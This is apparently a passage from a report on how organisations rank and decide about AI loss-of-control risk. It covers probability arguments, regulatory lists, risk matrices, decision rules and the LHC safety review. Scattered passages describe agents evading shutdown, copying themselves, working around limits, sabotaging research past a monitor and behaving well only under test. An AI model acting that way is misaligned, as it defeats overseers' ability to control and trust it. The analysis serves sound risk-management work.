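Very low estimates have a special weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied it with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. When a report concludes that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the probability if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

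P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument holds, weighted by the chance that it holds. The second is the risk if the argument fails, weighted by the chance of that. Suppose a developer claims that the risk of a system escaping its control is one in a million. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. Then

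P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's claim. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the developer's calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

A 1% chance that an argument has a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, because its model leaves out something important, or because somebody miscalculated. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are,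 the whole argument has only about a 97% chance of being right.

The formula makes little difference when the claimed risk is substantial. With the same 1% figures, a claimed risk of 10% becomes 9.9%. The formula matters most for claims that catastrophe is impossible or nearly impossible. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an argument that today's methods can never produce a dangerous system, and thinks the risk would be 5% if the argument were wrong. They should put the overall risk at 0.5%, not zero. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%, since an argument that catastrophe is almost certain may also be flawed.

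The formula does not provide the missing numbers. If the reviewer put the risk if there were a flaw at 0.01% instead of 1%, the answer would fall from about one in 10,000 to about two in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly point out that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong.

A second, independent argument reduces the dependence on these guesses. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The developer's total risk is then about two in a million, even if the risk is 1% when both are flawed. Arguments about AI are seldom so independent. Two sets of safety tests may both rely on the model not recognising that it is being tested, and both would fail if it did.

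## How the risk is ranked against near-term harms

Organisations have to rank their risks even when nobody agrees on the probabilities. Many start from an official list, but only some of these lists include loss of control.

### NIST's test of evidence

In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published a supplement on generative AI to its general framework for managing AI risks. The supplement, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident false statements, leaks of personal data, harmful bias and easier cyberattacks. NIST focused on risks that already had empirical evidence. It left out speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems, and loss of control is not on the list.

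The exclusion fits NIST's definition of risk, which combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. But NIST did not apply its test strictly. The first risk on the list is easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST cites research in which the language models of the time gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine, and concedes that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes. NIST probably listed the risk anyway because such an attack would be so severe, and severity would be a reason to list loss of control too.

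The list does include some things that could lead to gradual loss of control. One of the 12 risks includes over-reliance on AI. A footnote also contains a warning about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations use the same model for decisions such as hiring or lending, so one flaw can affect them all. The invented bank from the earlier section would be in this position if its competitors had bought the same lending model.

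The profile is voluntary, but *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that companies that adopt the profile's measures may be able to cite them in their defence against negligence claims. A company that builds its risk register mainly for that purpose has little reason to add a risk beyond the twelve the profile lists.

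NIST is revising the parent framework, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, but had not published a new version by early December 2026. The White House ordered the revision in July 2025. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog post about the changes, predicts that NIST will remove certain language and keep the four core functions. A revision along those lines would not add speculative risks to the framework.

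With the attack on Hugging Face as evidence, the risk of AI agents breaking their instructions and harming outsiders would now pass NIST's own test, though the risk of human extinction still would not. NIST has begun to work separately on incidents involving such agents, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on handling AI incidents, including harm from malfunctions and unintended actions.

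The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", but it means AI of any kind. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A recent US document about the risks of superintelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as chatbots.

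### The EU Code and California's law

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet those duties, but the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to providers of these models.

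According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Lohn's brief, developers that sign must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer describes how harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This makes loss of control hard to ignore, but developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

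California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a more exact test. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

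- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. All must publish transparency reports, but only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An analysis by the California State Assembly defines "large" as having annual revenue above $500 million. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. That is a small sum for a company of that size. An earlier version of the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' safety plans, according to the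 Assembly's analysis of that version.

The attack on Hugging Face resembles the second kind of conduct, a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but nobody has reported losses close to the threshold. Gradual loss of control would be hard to fit into the definition because it involves no single incident. Most near-term harms also fall outside the definition. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law focuses on catastrophe rather than bias, misinformation or privacy.

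The lists conflict less than they seem to, because they are for different readers. NIST wrote for organisations of every kind, while the EU and California wrote for the few developers that train the most advanced models. Neither the Code's safety chapter nor SB 53 places any duties on a hospital that only uses a model. A list based on evidence can leave out a disaster until it has happened. If risks are chosen by severity instead, any disaster that someone can imagine may qualify. California's phrase "foreseeable and material" is meant to prevent this, but people who disagree about loss of control will also disagree about whether it is foreseeable.

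### What the World Economic Forum's survey measures

The best-known general ranking is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026. More than 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, universities and other fields assessed 33 risks for its survey. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten years. This is the largest rise of any risk between the two-year and ten-year lists.

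The 8th and 30th places come from different questions. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and 4% picked AI. If all 1,300 answered, that is about 50 people. The longer-term rankings use severity scores for each risk. A risk can therefore rank high on the first question because a small group is very worried about it, even if most respondents score its severity low. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms as still distant, or count them under other risks such as misinformation, which ranks 2nd over two years.

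The 5th-place ranking is weak evidence about loss of control because the category is much wider. The report's chapter on AI covers labour markets, societies and global security, so a respondent who expects mass unemployment would give the same answer as one who expects a machine takeover. All three rankings also predate the agent incidents of July 2026.

A perception survey can show what influential people worry about, which may help an organisation guess what its regulators and investors will ask about next. It can't show how likely a risk is, and the World Economic Forum says it does not offer predictions. Rankings also change with the news. After a year of uncertainty over trade, economic confrontation between countries had risen eight places on the two-year list. The danger may really have grown, but a risk that has not yet made news can't rise this way.

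### How a risk matrix works

Most organisations rank their own risks with a matrix. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, multiply the two scores and deal with the highest totals first. An invented payments company might use this scale:

| Score | Chance of happening in a year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $100,000 to $1 million |
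| 3 | 5% to 20% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $100 million |

The company compares an ordinary data leak with a severe control failure, in which its AI agents corrupt customers' accounts and keep evading attempts to stop them.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 30% | $2 million | 4 × 3 = 12 | $0.6 million |
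| Severe control failure | 0.5% | $500 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | $2.5 million |

Expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. The control failure's expected loss is about four times the leak's, but its score in the matrix is less than half the leak's.

The matrix ranks the risks in the wrong order because its scores rise much more slowly than the losses they represent. The control failure would cost 250 times as much as the leak, but its impact score is only two thirds higher. A risk with a likelihood score of 1 can also never score more than 5 in total, however large the loss. A 60% chance of losing $50,000 gets the same total, although its expected loss is $30,000.

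The end categories make this worse, because "under 1%" has no lower limit and "over $100 million" has no upper one. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing slightly more than $100 million and a 0.9% chance of losing $5 billion both score 5, although the expected loss is about ten cents for the first and $45 million for the second.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out these problems more generally in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, and that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs. Its ratings can be worse than random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe events tend to be rarer. Organisations need a matrix most in such cases, because a risk that is both likelier and more harmful than another clearly ranks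 higher. Severe AI risks and everyday AI errors fit this pattern.

The score also depends on what the company means by "loss of control". Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill whose definition includes an AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The wholesaler's invoice-splitting agent would meet that definition. A company with many agents might expect such an incident every year and score it 5 × 1, while a catastrophe would score 1 × 5. Both scores equal 5, so a register entry that gives only "loss of control" and the total could refer to either.

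Risks with low scores may never reach the board. In the draft NIST guideline *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) explains how risk registers from lower levels of an organisation feed into the enterprise's overall risk profile. If each department passes on only its ten highest-scoring risks, the control failure may be left out. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. The expected losses in the second table allow this comparison, but calculating them requires a probability.

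### In defence of the matrix

The matrix's ranking can be defended on the grounds that the 0.5% is a guess, whereas the company can estimate the chance of a data leak from past cases. The two expected losses are equal when the chance of a control failure is 0.12%, since 0.12% of $500 million is $0.6 million. The control failure should come first only if its chance is higher than that. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by far more than the factor of four between 0.12% and 0.5%.

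Expected losses are also easy to manipulate. A manager who wants a bigger budget could describe a failure that costs $50 billion, keep the 0.5%, and get an expected loss of $250 million a year, which would be far larger than anything else on the list. The matrix limits this because no impact can score more than 5. It is also quick to use, and people who would refuse to choose between 0.1% and 0.5% can usually agree on "rare".

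These are good reasons to distrust the $2.5 million, but they don't justify a score of 5 either. A likelihood score of 1 covers everything under 1%, including chances both above and below 0.12%. So the company doesn't know which risk is larger, but scores of 12 and 5 make it look as if it does. It would do better to record the likelihood as unknown and note the 0.12%, so that directors can see what the ranking depends on.

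The severe risk may stay low on the list even after more careful arithmetic. Suppose the company is worth only $100 million. Its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss from the control failure is $0.5 million, slightly less than from the leak. Customers and other firms would bear the other $400 million of the damage. A company could therefore rank its own risks correctly and still rank low a risk that matters a great deal to everybody else, which is one reason for governments to regulate such risks.

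### Ranking without a single score

One alternative is to keep separate lists for different time horizons, as the World Economic Forum does. The data leak might then top the list for the coming year, while severe loss of control would be ranked against other slow or uncertain dangers on a ten-year list. This stops everyday problems from crowding out the severe risk. But budgets are usually annual, so a risk on the ten-year list can go unfunded indefinitely. Experts also disagree about which list loss of control belongs on, because their estimates of when AI could take over from people differ by centuries.

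Sorting risks by how long the organisation needs to prepare would help, because it can estimate that much better than the date of a catastrophe. If the payments company would need 18 months to replace the agents that handle its transactions, it has to plan for that now, whoever is right about the timing.

A second alternative is a watch list of risks that the organisation does not score but reviews when certain events happen. The company could review severe loss of control if an evaluator found that an AI system had copied itself and avoided shutdown, if its supplier reported a critical safety incident, or if one of its own departments wanted to let an agent move money without approval. The last trigger is the most dependable because the company doesn't rely on anyone else to report it.

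Each trigger should come with a named person and an action. Otherwise people may carry on after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. A watch list also depends on getting a warning. Relying on one is reasonable if AI's dangers grow gradually, but less so if a capable system behaves well only in tests.

The third alternative is to rank risks by what the organisation can change. Stix and colleagues recommend working on an AI system's environment because researchers still understand too little about how its capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. An organisation can do this without estimating any probability.

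The US bank regulator OCC (2026) takes a similar approach in its framework for bank examiners. It suggests classifying AI uses by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system and how closely people oversee it. How advanced the technology is matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it mostly adds to existing ones such as credit and operational risk. This works well for a biased lending model, which clearly belongs under credit and compliance, but less well for a failure that begins at a developer and reaches many banks at once, because each bank would record only its own part.

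Another way to rank by what can change is to compare precautions instead of risks. Suppose the payments company could spend $400,000 a year to halve the chance of a data leak, or $20,000 a year on tighter permissions that reduce the chance of a severe control failure by a fifth. Halving the chance of a leak saves an expected $300,000, less than it costs. The tighter permissions save an expected $500,000 if the 0.5% estimate for a control failure is right. If the true chance is only a tenth of that, the control failure is a smaller risk than the leak, but the permissions still save an expected $50,000, more than their cost. The company can therefore choose the tighter permissions without knowing which risk is larger.

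The weakness of this method is that it ranks risks low if the organisation cannot influence them, however severe they are. The payments company can do nothing about the chance that a developer loses control of a model the company has never used. That risk would come last, so the company would also need to keep it on a watch list.

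## Rules for deciding when nobody agrees on the probability

An organisation can compare precautions to see which are good value, but it still has to decide how much income to give up for safety when its advisers disagree about the danger. Decision theorists, engineers and regulators have developed several rules for such choices, and these rules can lead to different choices even when the facts are the same.

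In an invented example, an organisation can give an AI agent broad access to its systems, limited access or none. Broad access earns $10 million a year, but a severe failure would cost $500 million. Limited access earns $7 million a year, and a severe failure would cost $50 million. Without the agent, the organisation gains and loses nothing. Its advisers' estimates of the chance of a severe failure range from 0.01% to 10% a year, and each adviser gives the same estimate for broad and limited access.

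### Expected value

An option's expected value is its gain minus the possible loss times the chance of that loss. If p is the yearly chance of failure, broad access is worth 10 − 500p million dollars and limited access is worth 7 − 50p million dollars.

| Chance of failure in a year | Broad access ($ million) | Limited access ($ million) | No access ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.95 | 6.995 | 0 |
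| 0.1% | 9.5 | 6.95 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −40 | 2 | 0 |

Broad and limited access are worth the same when 450p = 3, so broad access is better only if the chance, p, is below 0.67%. Limited access is better than no access if p is below 14%, which is higher than any adviser's estimate. Advisers who go by expected value can therefore agree to use the agent without agreeing on a probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of break-even analysis when uncertainty is bounded, meaning that people accept a range but don't know where in it the truth lies. The analysis can't settle the choice between broad and limited access here, because 0.67% falls inside the range.

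If the organisation picks a single figure, its decision will depend on which one it picks. Broad access comes out better at the lowest estimate and at the geometric mean, about 0.3%. Limited access comes out better at the highest estimate and at the ordinary midpoint of the range, about 5%. Under an old rule called the principle of insufficient reason, people who know nothing about the odds should treat the possibilities as equally likely, but Sunstein calls this rule essentially arbitrary.

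An organisation that always chooses the option with the highest expected value should do well in the long run, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many separate decisions. However, a large enough loss could bankrupt it before it collects the later gains. At a 0.5% annual chance of severe failure, broad access has the highest expected value, but the chance of at least one such failure in ten years is about 5%.

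Expected value also gives strange results when the possible loss is extremely large. Suppose one adviser adds a one-in-a-billion yearly chance that broad access leads to human extinction, and the organisation values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. The expected loss is then $80 million a year, eight times the gain, so this one guess outweighs everything else the advisers know. An adviser who also counted future generations could get the same result from a far smaller chance.

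Ord and colleagues' formula raises very low estimates of risk to allow for the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. They considered whether this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, in case that destroyed the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses balance out. This answer helps less with AI, because researchers have described ways in which people could lose control of it, and they disagree about how likely these are. The organisation could ignore every risk below some minimum probability, but any minimum would be arbitrary.

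### Precaution and maximin

Under the precautionary principle, people err on the side of caution when they are uncertain. Its strictest form is the maximin rule, under which a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a year with a severe failure, the organisation would be $490 million down with broad access and $43 million down with limited access. Maximin therefore favours no access, even if every adviser put the chance of failure at one in a billion.

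Sunstein illustrates the appeal of the rule with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would be wise to choose B. Another philosopher, John Rawls, thought that maximin made most sense when three conditions held together:

- People cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
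- They care very little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in something they can hardly accept.

The organisation only partly meets the first condition, since its advisers agree on a range. It fails the second if $7 million a year matters to it. The third depends on whether it could survive losing $43 million.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, but Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. People who use maximin therefore still have to argue about probability, but they do so earlier, when they decide which worst cases to consider.

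Some economists object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that people have probabilities to work with. Milton Friedman thought that they always do, since we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that one could infer such probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty.

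Sunstein takes the cost of maximin more seriously. People who could remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1 would do so without a rule, but real precautions are expensive. A society that faced many possible catastrophes could spend everything on preventing the first and have nothing left for serious harms that were 90% likely. Advocates once applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that Sunstein thinks now look badly out of date. His earlier article *Maximin* (2020) concludes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation and warns that strict rules could prevent technological "miracles", which are unlikely or uncertain advances with enormous benefits.

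Sunstein finds maximin most attractive when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it costs little. By that standard, the organisation has a strong reason to prefer limited access to broad access, because giving up $3 million a year improves its worst outcome by $447 million. It has a weaker reason to refuse all access, because giving up another $7 million a year would improve its worst outcome by only a further $43 million.

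A milder version of maximin chooses the option with the highest worst-case *expected value* across the advisers' range of estimates. The worst expected value is −$40 million for broad access, $2 million for limited access and zero for no access, so the rule favours limited access. This version uses the advisers' estimates, but the most pessimistic one determines the choice. If the organisation hired another adviser who put the chance at 15%, the worst expected value of limited access would fall to −$0.5 million, and the rule would favour refusing access.

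### Minimax regret

The lecture slides *Robust decision-making* (2025) define regret as the "cost" of choosing "incorrectly". To apply minimax regret, the organisation works out how far each option falls short of the best one at each probability, then chooses the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. In this example, each option's shortfall is largest at one end of the probability range.

| Option | Regret if the chance is 0.01% ($ million) | Regret if the chance is 10% ($ million) | Largest regret ($ million) |
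|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Limited access | 2.955 | 0 | 2.955 |
| No access | 9.95 | 2 | 9.95 |

Limited access is the best option by a wide margin. The rule is attractive because it counts missed gains as well as losses, whereas maximin leaves out what the organisation gives up by being cautious.

The standard objection to minimising the maximum regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a supplier also offers full autonomy, which earns $60 million a year and loses $2 billion in a failure. If the chance of failure is 0.01%, full autonomy is by far the best option, so limited access has a regret of $52.8 million and broad access $49.9 million. If the chance is 10%, full autonomy has a regret of $142 million. With full autonomy on offer, broad access has the smallest maximum regret, so the organisation would switch to it from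 limited access even though it rejects full autonomy.

The result also depends on how the directors define regret. The table compares expected values at different probabilities. If the directors instead compare outcomes once they know whether a failure has happened, their largest regret is $490 million for broad access, $43 million for limited access and $10 million for none, so they would refuse access.

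### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, analysts at the research organisation RAND, began developing robust decision making in the early 1990s while working on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. They call an action robust if they expect it to do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. The method uses computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast.

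The organisation can do a small version of the method by hand. Its loss estimates could also be wrong, so it tests each of four probabilities (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%) with losses at half, one and three times the original estimates. Broad access has a positive expected value in eight of the 12 combinations, and limited access in 11. Limited access has a negative expected value, −$8 million, only when the probability is 10% and losses are three times the original estimates.

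Once the organisation knows where an option fails, it can try to redesign that option. Suppose it could spend $1 million a year on a daily payment limit that cuts the loss under limited access from $50 million to $20 million. The improved option would earn $6 million and break even in the worst of the 12 futures. None of the earlier rules would have led anyone to look for this option, because they only rank existing options.

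The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the futures and decide what counts as a reasonable job. Doing a reasonable job in 11 out of 12 futures isn't the same as a 92% chance of success, and adding more futures with high losses would make limited access look worse. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that climate and disaster planners widely use robust decision making, but that it remains largely untested for the most advanced AI.

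### Thresholds agreed in advance

Safety engineers often agree on how much risk is acceptable before they assess a particular system. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Deciding early makes it harder for people to relax their standards once they have money or reputations at stake.

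The organisation's board could decide to give the agent broad access only if the yearly chance of a severe failure is below 0.67%. But even with no failures, it would need about 450 years of experience to be 95% confident that the agent meets this threshold. It could instead pool one year of records from 450 similar organisations, but only if their failures were independent, which is unlikely if they all use the same model.

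A threshold is easier to apply when it is based on something people can observe. For example, the board could decide now that it will withdraw the agent's permission to make payments as soon as the agent works around a limit. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, and that these thresholds often leave out the circumstances that determine whether a capability leads to harm.

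They also warn about thresholds that measure only the added risk of a new system, because the total can rise without anyone crossing a threshold. If the organisation starts with a 0.3% chance of failure and accepts any upgrade that raises the chance by no more than a fifth, it could pass 0.67% after five upgrades. A fixed limit on total risk avoids this. A safety margin, such as requiring an estimate well below the limit, would also leave room for assessment errors.

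### Paying for information, and the evidence dilemma

The organisation could pay for a study before choosing. Suppose its advisers conclude that the chance of failure is either 0.1% or 5%, and consider both equally credible. Without further information, limited access is the best choice, with an expected value of $5.7 million. A perfect study would show which probability is right, so the organisation could choose broad access in the first case, worth $9.5 million, and limited access in the second, worth $4.5 million. The average is $7 million, about $1.3 million more than without the study. The study is therefore worth up to that amount for one year's decision, and more if its findings stay valid for longer.

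The regret table can be used to cap the value of information even when nobody agrees on the probability. An organisation that would otherwise choose limited access can gain at most $2.955 million a year from perfect information, because that is the most it could lose by that choice compared with the best option. Real studies are worth less, especially if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

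Collecting information also takes time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful policies, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society vulnerable. Sunstein adds that officials can seldom calculate whether a delay is worthwhile, because they lack the information they would be waiting for.

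The dilemma is milder for the organisation because it can learn while giving the agent limited access. This costs it at most about $3 million a year in expected income compared with broad access, and it can widen the agent's permissions later. Governments have fewer halfway options, and one of their two possible mistakes may be easier to correct than the other. A parliament can repeal a bad law, though it may be slow, but nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. But if the danger turned out to be unreal, people who had gone without better medicines during a long pause would also have suffered a permanent loss.

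### When other people bear the loss

The sums so far assume that the organisation would pay for all the damage. Now suppose it is worth only $100 million, like the payments company in the previous section, so outsiders would bear the other $400 million of damage from a broad-access failure. Broad access is then worth 10 − 100p to the organisation, and it beats limited access whenever the chance of failure is below 6%, instead of 0.67%.

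| Rule | If the organisation pays for all the damage | If it loses at most $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.01% | Broad | Broad |
| Expected value at 5% | Limited | Broad |
| Expected value at 10% | Limited | Limited |
| Worst outcome (maximin) | None | None |
| Best worst-case expected value | Limited | Limited |
| Minimax regret over the range | Limited | Broad |

The agent is just as dangerous as before. At a 5% chance of failure, giving it broad access has an expected value of $5 million for the organisation but imposes an expected loss of $20 million a year on people who had no say in the decision.

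Economists call a cost to third parties an externality, and Chin uses the concept to distinguish AI risks that spill over to outsiders from those that mostly affect the people involved. Bengio and colleagues treat externalities as a market failure that gives AI companies too little reason to invest in safety. They give the example of fake intimate images, where the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer.

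Legal liability can make the organisation pay some of the cost, but only up to what it owns. A regulator could go further by limiting agents' permissions or requiring insurance for the full $500 million. An organisation that cares about outsiders can also use the full loss in its own calculations.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, "no access" is worth zero because it keeps the organisation safe. In reality, other people's agents could still harm it, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. No option guarantees a good outcome when a failure begins elsewhere, and an organisation that follows maximin might give up the agent's benefits for very little protection.

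The assumption that both kinds of access have the same chance of failure is also an unrealistic simplification. Tighter permissions should prevent some failures and make others less damaging. If limited access halved the chance of failure, it would be worth 7 − 25p, and the break-even point with broad access would fall slightly, from 0.67% to 0.63%.

The biggest omission is irreversible harm to everyone. People can sue, rebuild and change the rules after a $500 million loss, but human extinction would leave nobody to compensate or to learn from the mistake. The argument that luck evens out over many decisions therefore doesn't apply. An organisation also can't tell from its own accounts whether it has the right to impose even a small chance of extinction on everyone else. If a thousand organisations each accept a tiny chance of starting the same catastrophe, the total risk may be one that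 none of them would have accepted alone.

### The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists have already faced a disputed risk of this kind. In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on the Large Hadron Collider. Critics feared that its collisions could create a microscopic black hole that would grow and destroy the Earth.

The law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) how the argument for the collider's safety changed several times. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that this one could under certain assumptions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, an effect that theory predicts but nobody had observed. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory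 questioned whether the effect was real.

CERN commissioned another review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Earth for billions of years. More than 3 × 10^22 of them have hit the planet with at least the energy of the collider's collisions. About 10^17 collisions were expected in each of the collider's two largest detectors over its lifetime, so the Earth had already been exposed to the equivalent of about 100,000 such experiments.

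The comparison has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. The review answers that even fast black holes would stop inside the Earth if they were electrically charged, and that neutral ones would stop inside much denser stars, which still exist. Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after 2004, but the review still states that black holes should evaporate this way, then argues that they would be harmless even if they didn't.

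Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments, each of which still helps if the one before it fails, but they didn't think the review should settle the question. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that there was only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for such a low figure.

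CERN's physicists avoided this kind of calculation. Johnson reports that the laboratory told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. At a talk by John Ellis, who co-wrote the review, a listener praised him for never using the word "probability", because critics could multiply any chance, however tiny, by the loss of the whole planet. The same problem makes expected value hard to use for extinction. Claiming a probability of zero avoids the problem but hides the chance that the safety argument is wrong.

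Johnson also argues that there were few disinterested experts, since about half the world's particle physicists used CERN for their research. He says the five people who wrote the review all worked in CERN's theory division, although the review lists one of them at an institute in Moscow. According to CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the laboratory's governing council asked CERN's own Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show the danger is real. Johnson suggests that judges who can't assess the physics should look at whose careers are at stake and how many judgement calls the safety argument requires.

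The collider found the Higgs boson and did not destroy the Earth. This doesn't prove that the decision was sound, since most people who take a reckless one-in-a-thousand gamble also get away with it. Even the Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if such collisions had destroyed the planet, nobody would be left to notice. Two researchers pointed out this flaw in the safety argument for an earlier American collider after it had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still found the risk to be tiny.

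The case for running the collider was stronger than any comparable case for superintelligence, because similar collisions occur in nature and nothing similar to superintelligence does. CERN could also have stopped the collider on its own, whereas if one AI developer pauses, its competitors may carry on. But refusing to run the collider would mainly have meant losing scientific knowledge, while giving up advanced AI could also mean losing medicines that would have saved lives. That makes Rawls's second condition, caring little about the gains, harder to meet for AI.

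## What AI developers do about the risk

AI developers mostly judge the safety of their own models, as CERN's physicists did for their collider. California and the EU now require some of this assessment, but developers still write most of the rules themselves, in their safety frameworks.

### How a safety framework works

A developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous and chooses a test for it. It then specifies the safeguard it must have once a model passes the test, and who decides whether that safeguard is good enough. People who promoted this approach in 2023 hoped that a company would have to hurry to build a safeguard once it had publicly said it was unsafe to go past a certain point without one.

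Suppose a developer fears that its agents could sabotage its research unnoticed. It gives a model 40 research tasks, each with a secret side job, such as planting a flaw in a program. If the model completes more than ten side jobs without a monitor catching it, nobody in the company may use the model until a better monitor catches 95 of 100 staged attempts. The chief executive makes the decision and informs the board.

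Every part of this invented framework can fail. The real danger may come from an ability the framework doesn't list. Tests may also reach saturation, where nearly all models get top marks and the results no longer show how far their abilities go. A monitor that catches sabotage staged by staff may miss sabotage by a model that is better at hiding it. The chief executive could raise the limit from ten to fifteen when a competitor is about to launch. A threshold agreed in advance only helps if the people it binds can't easily change it.

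### Anthropic's rewritten policy

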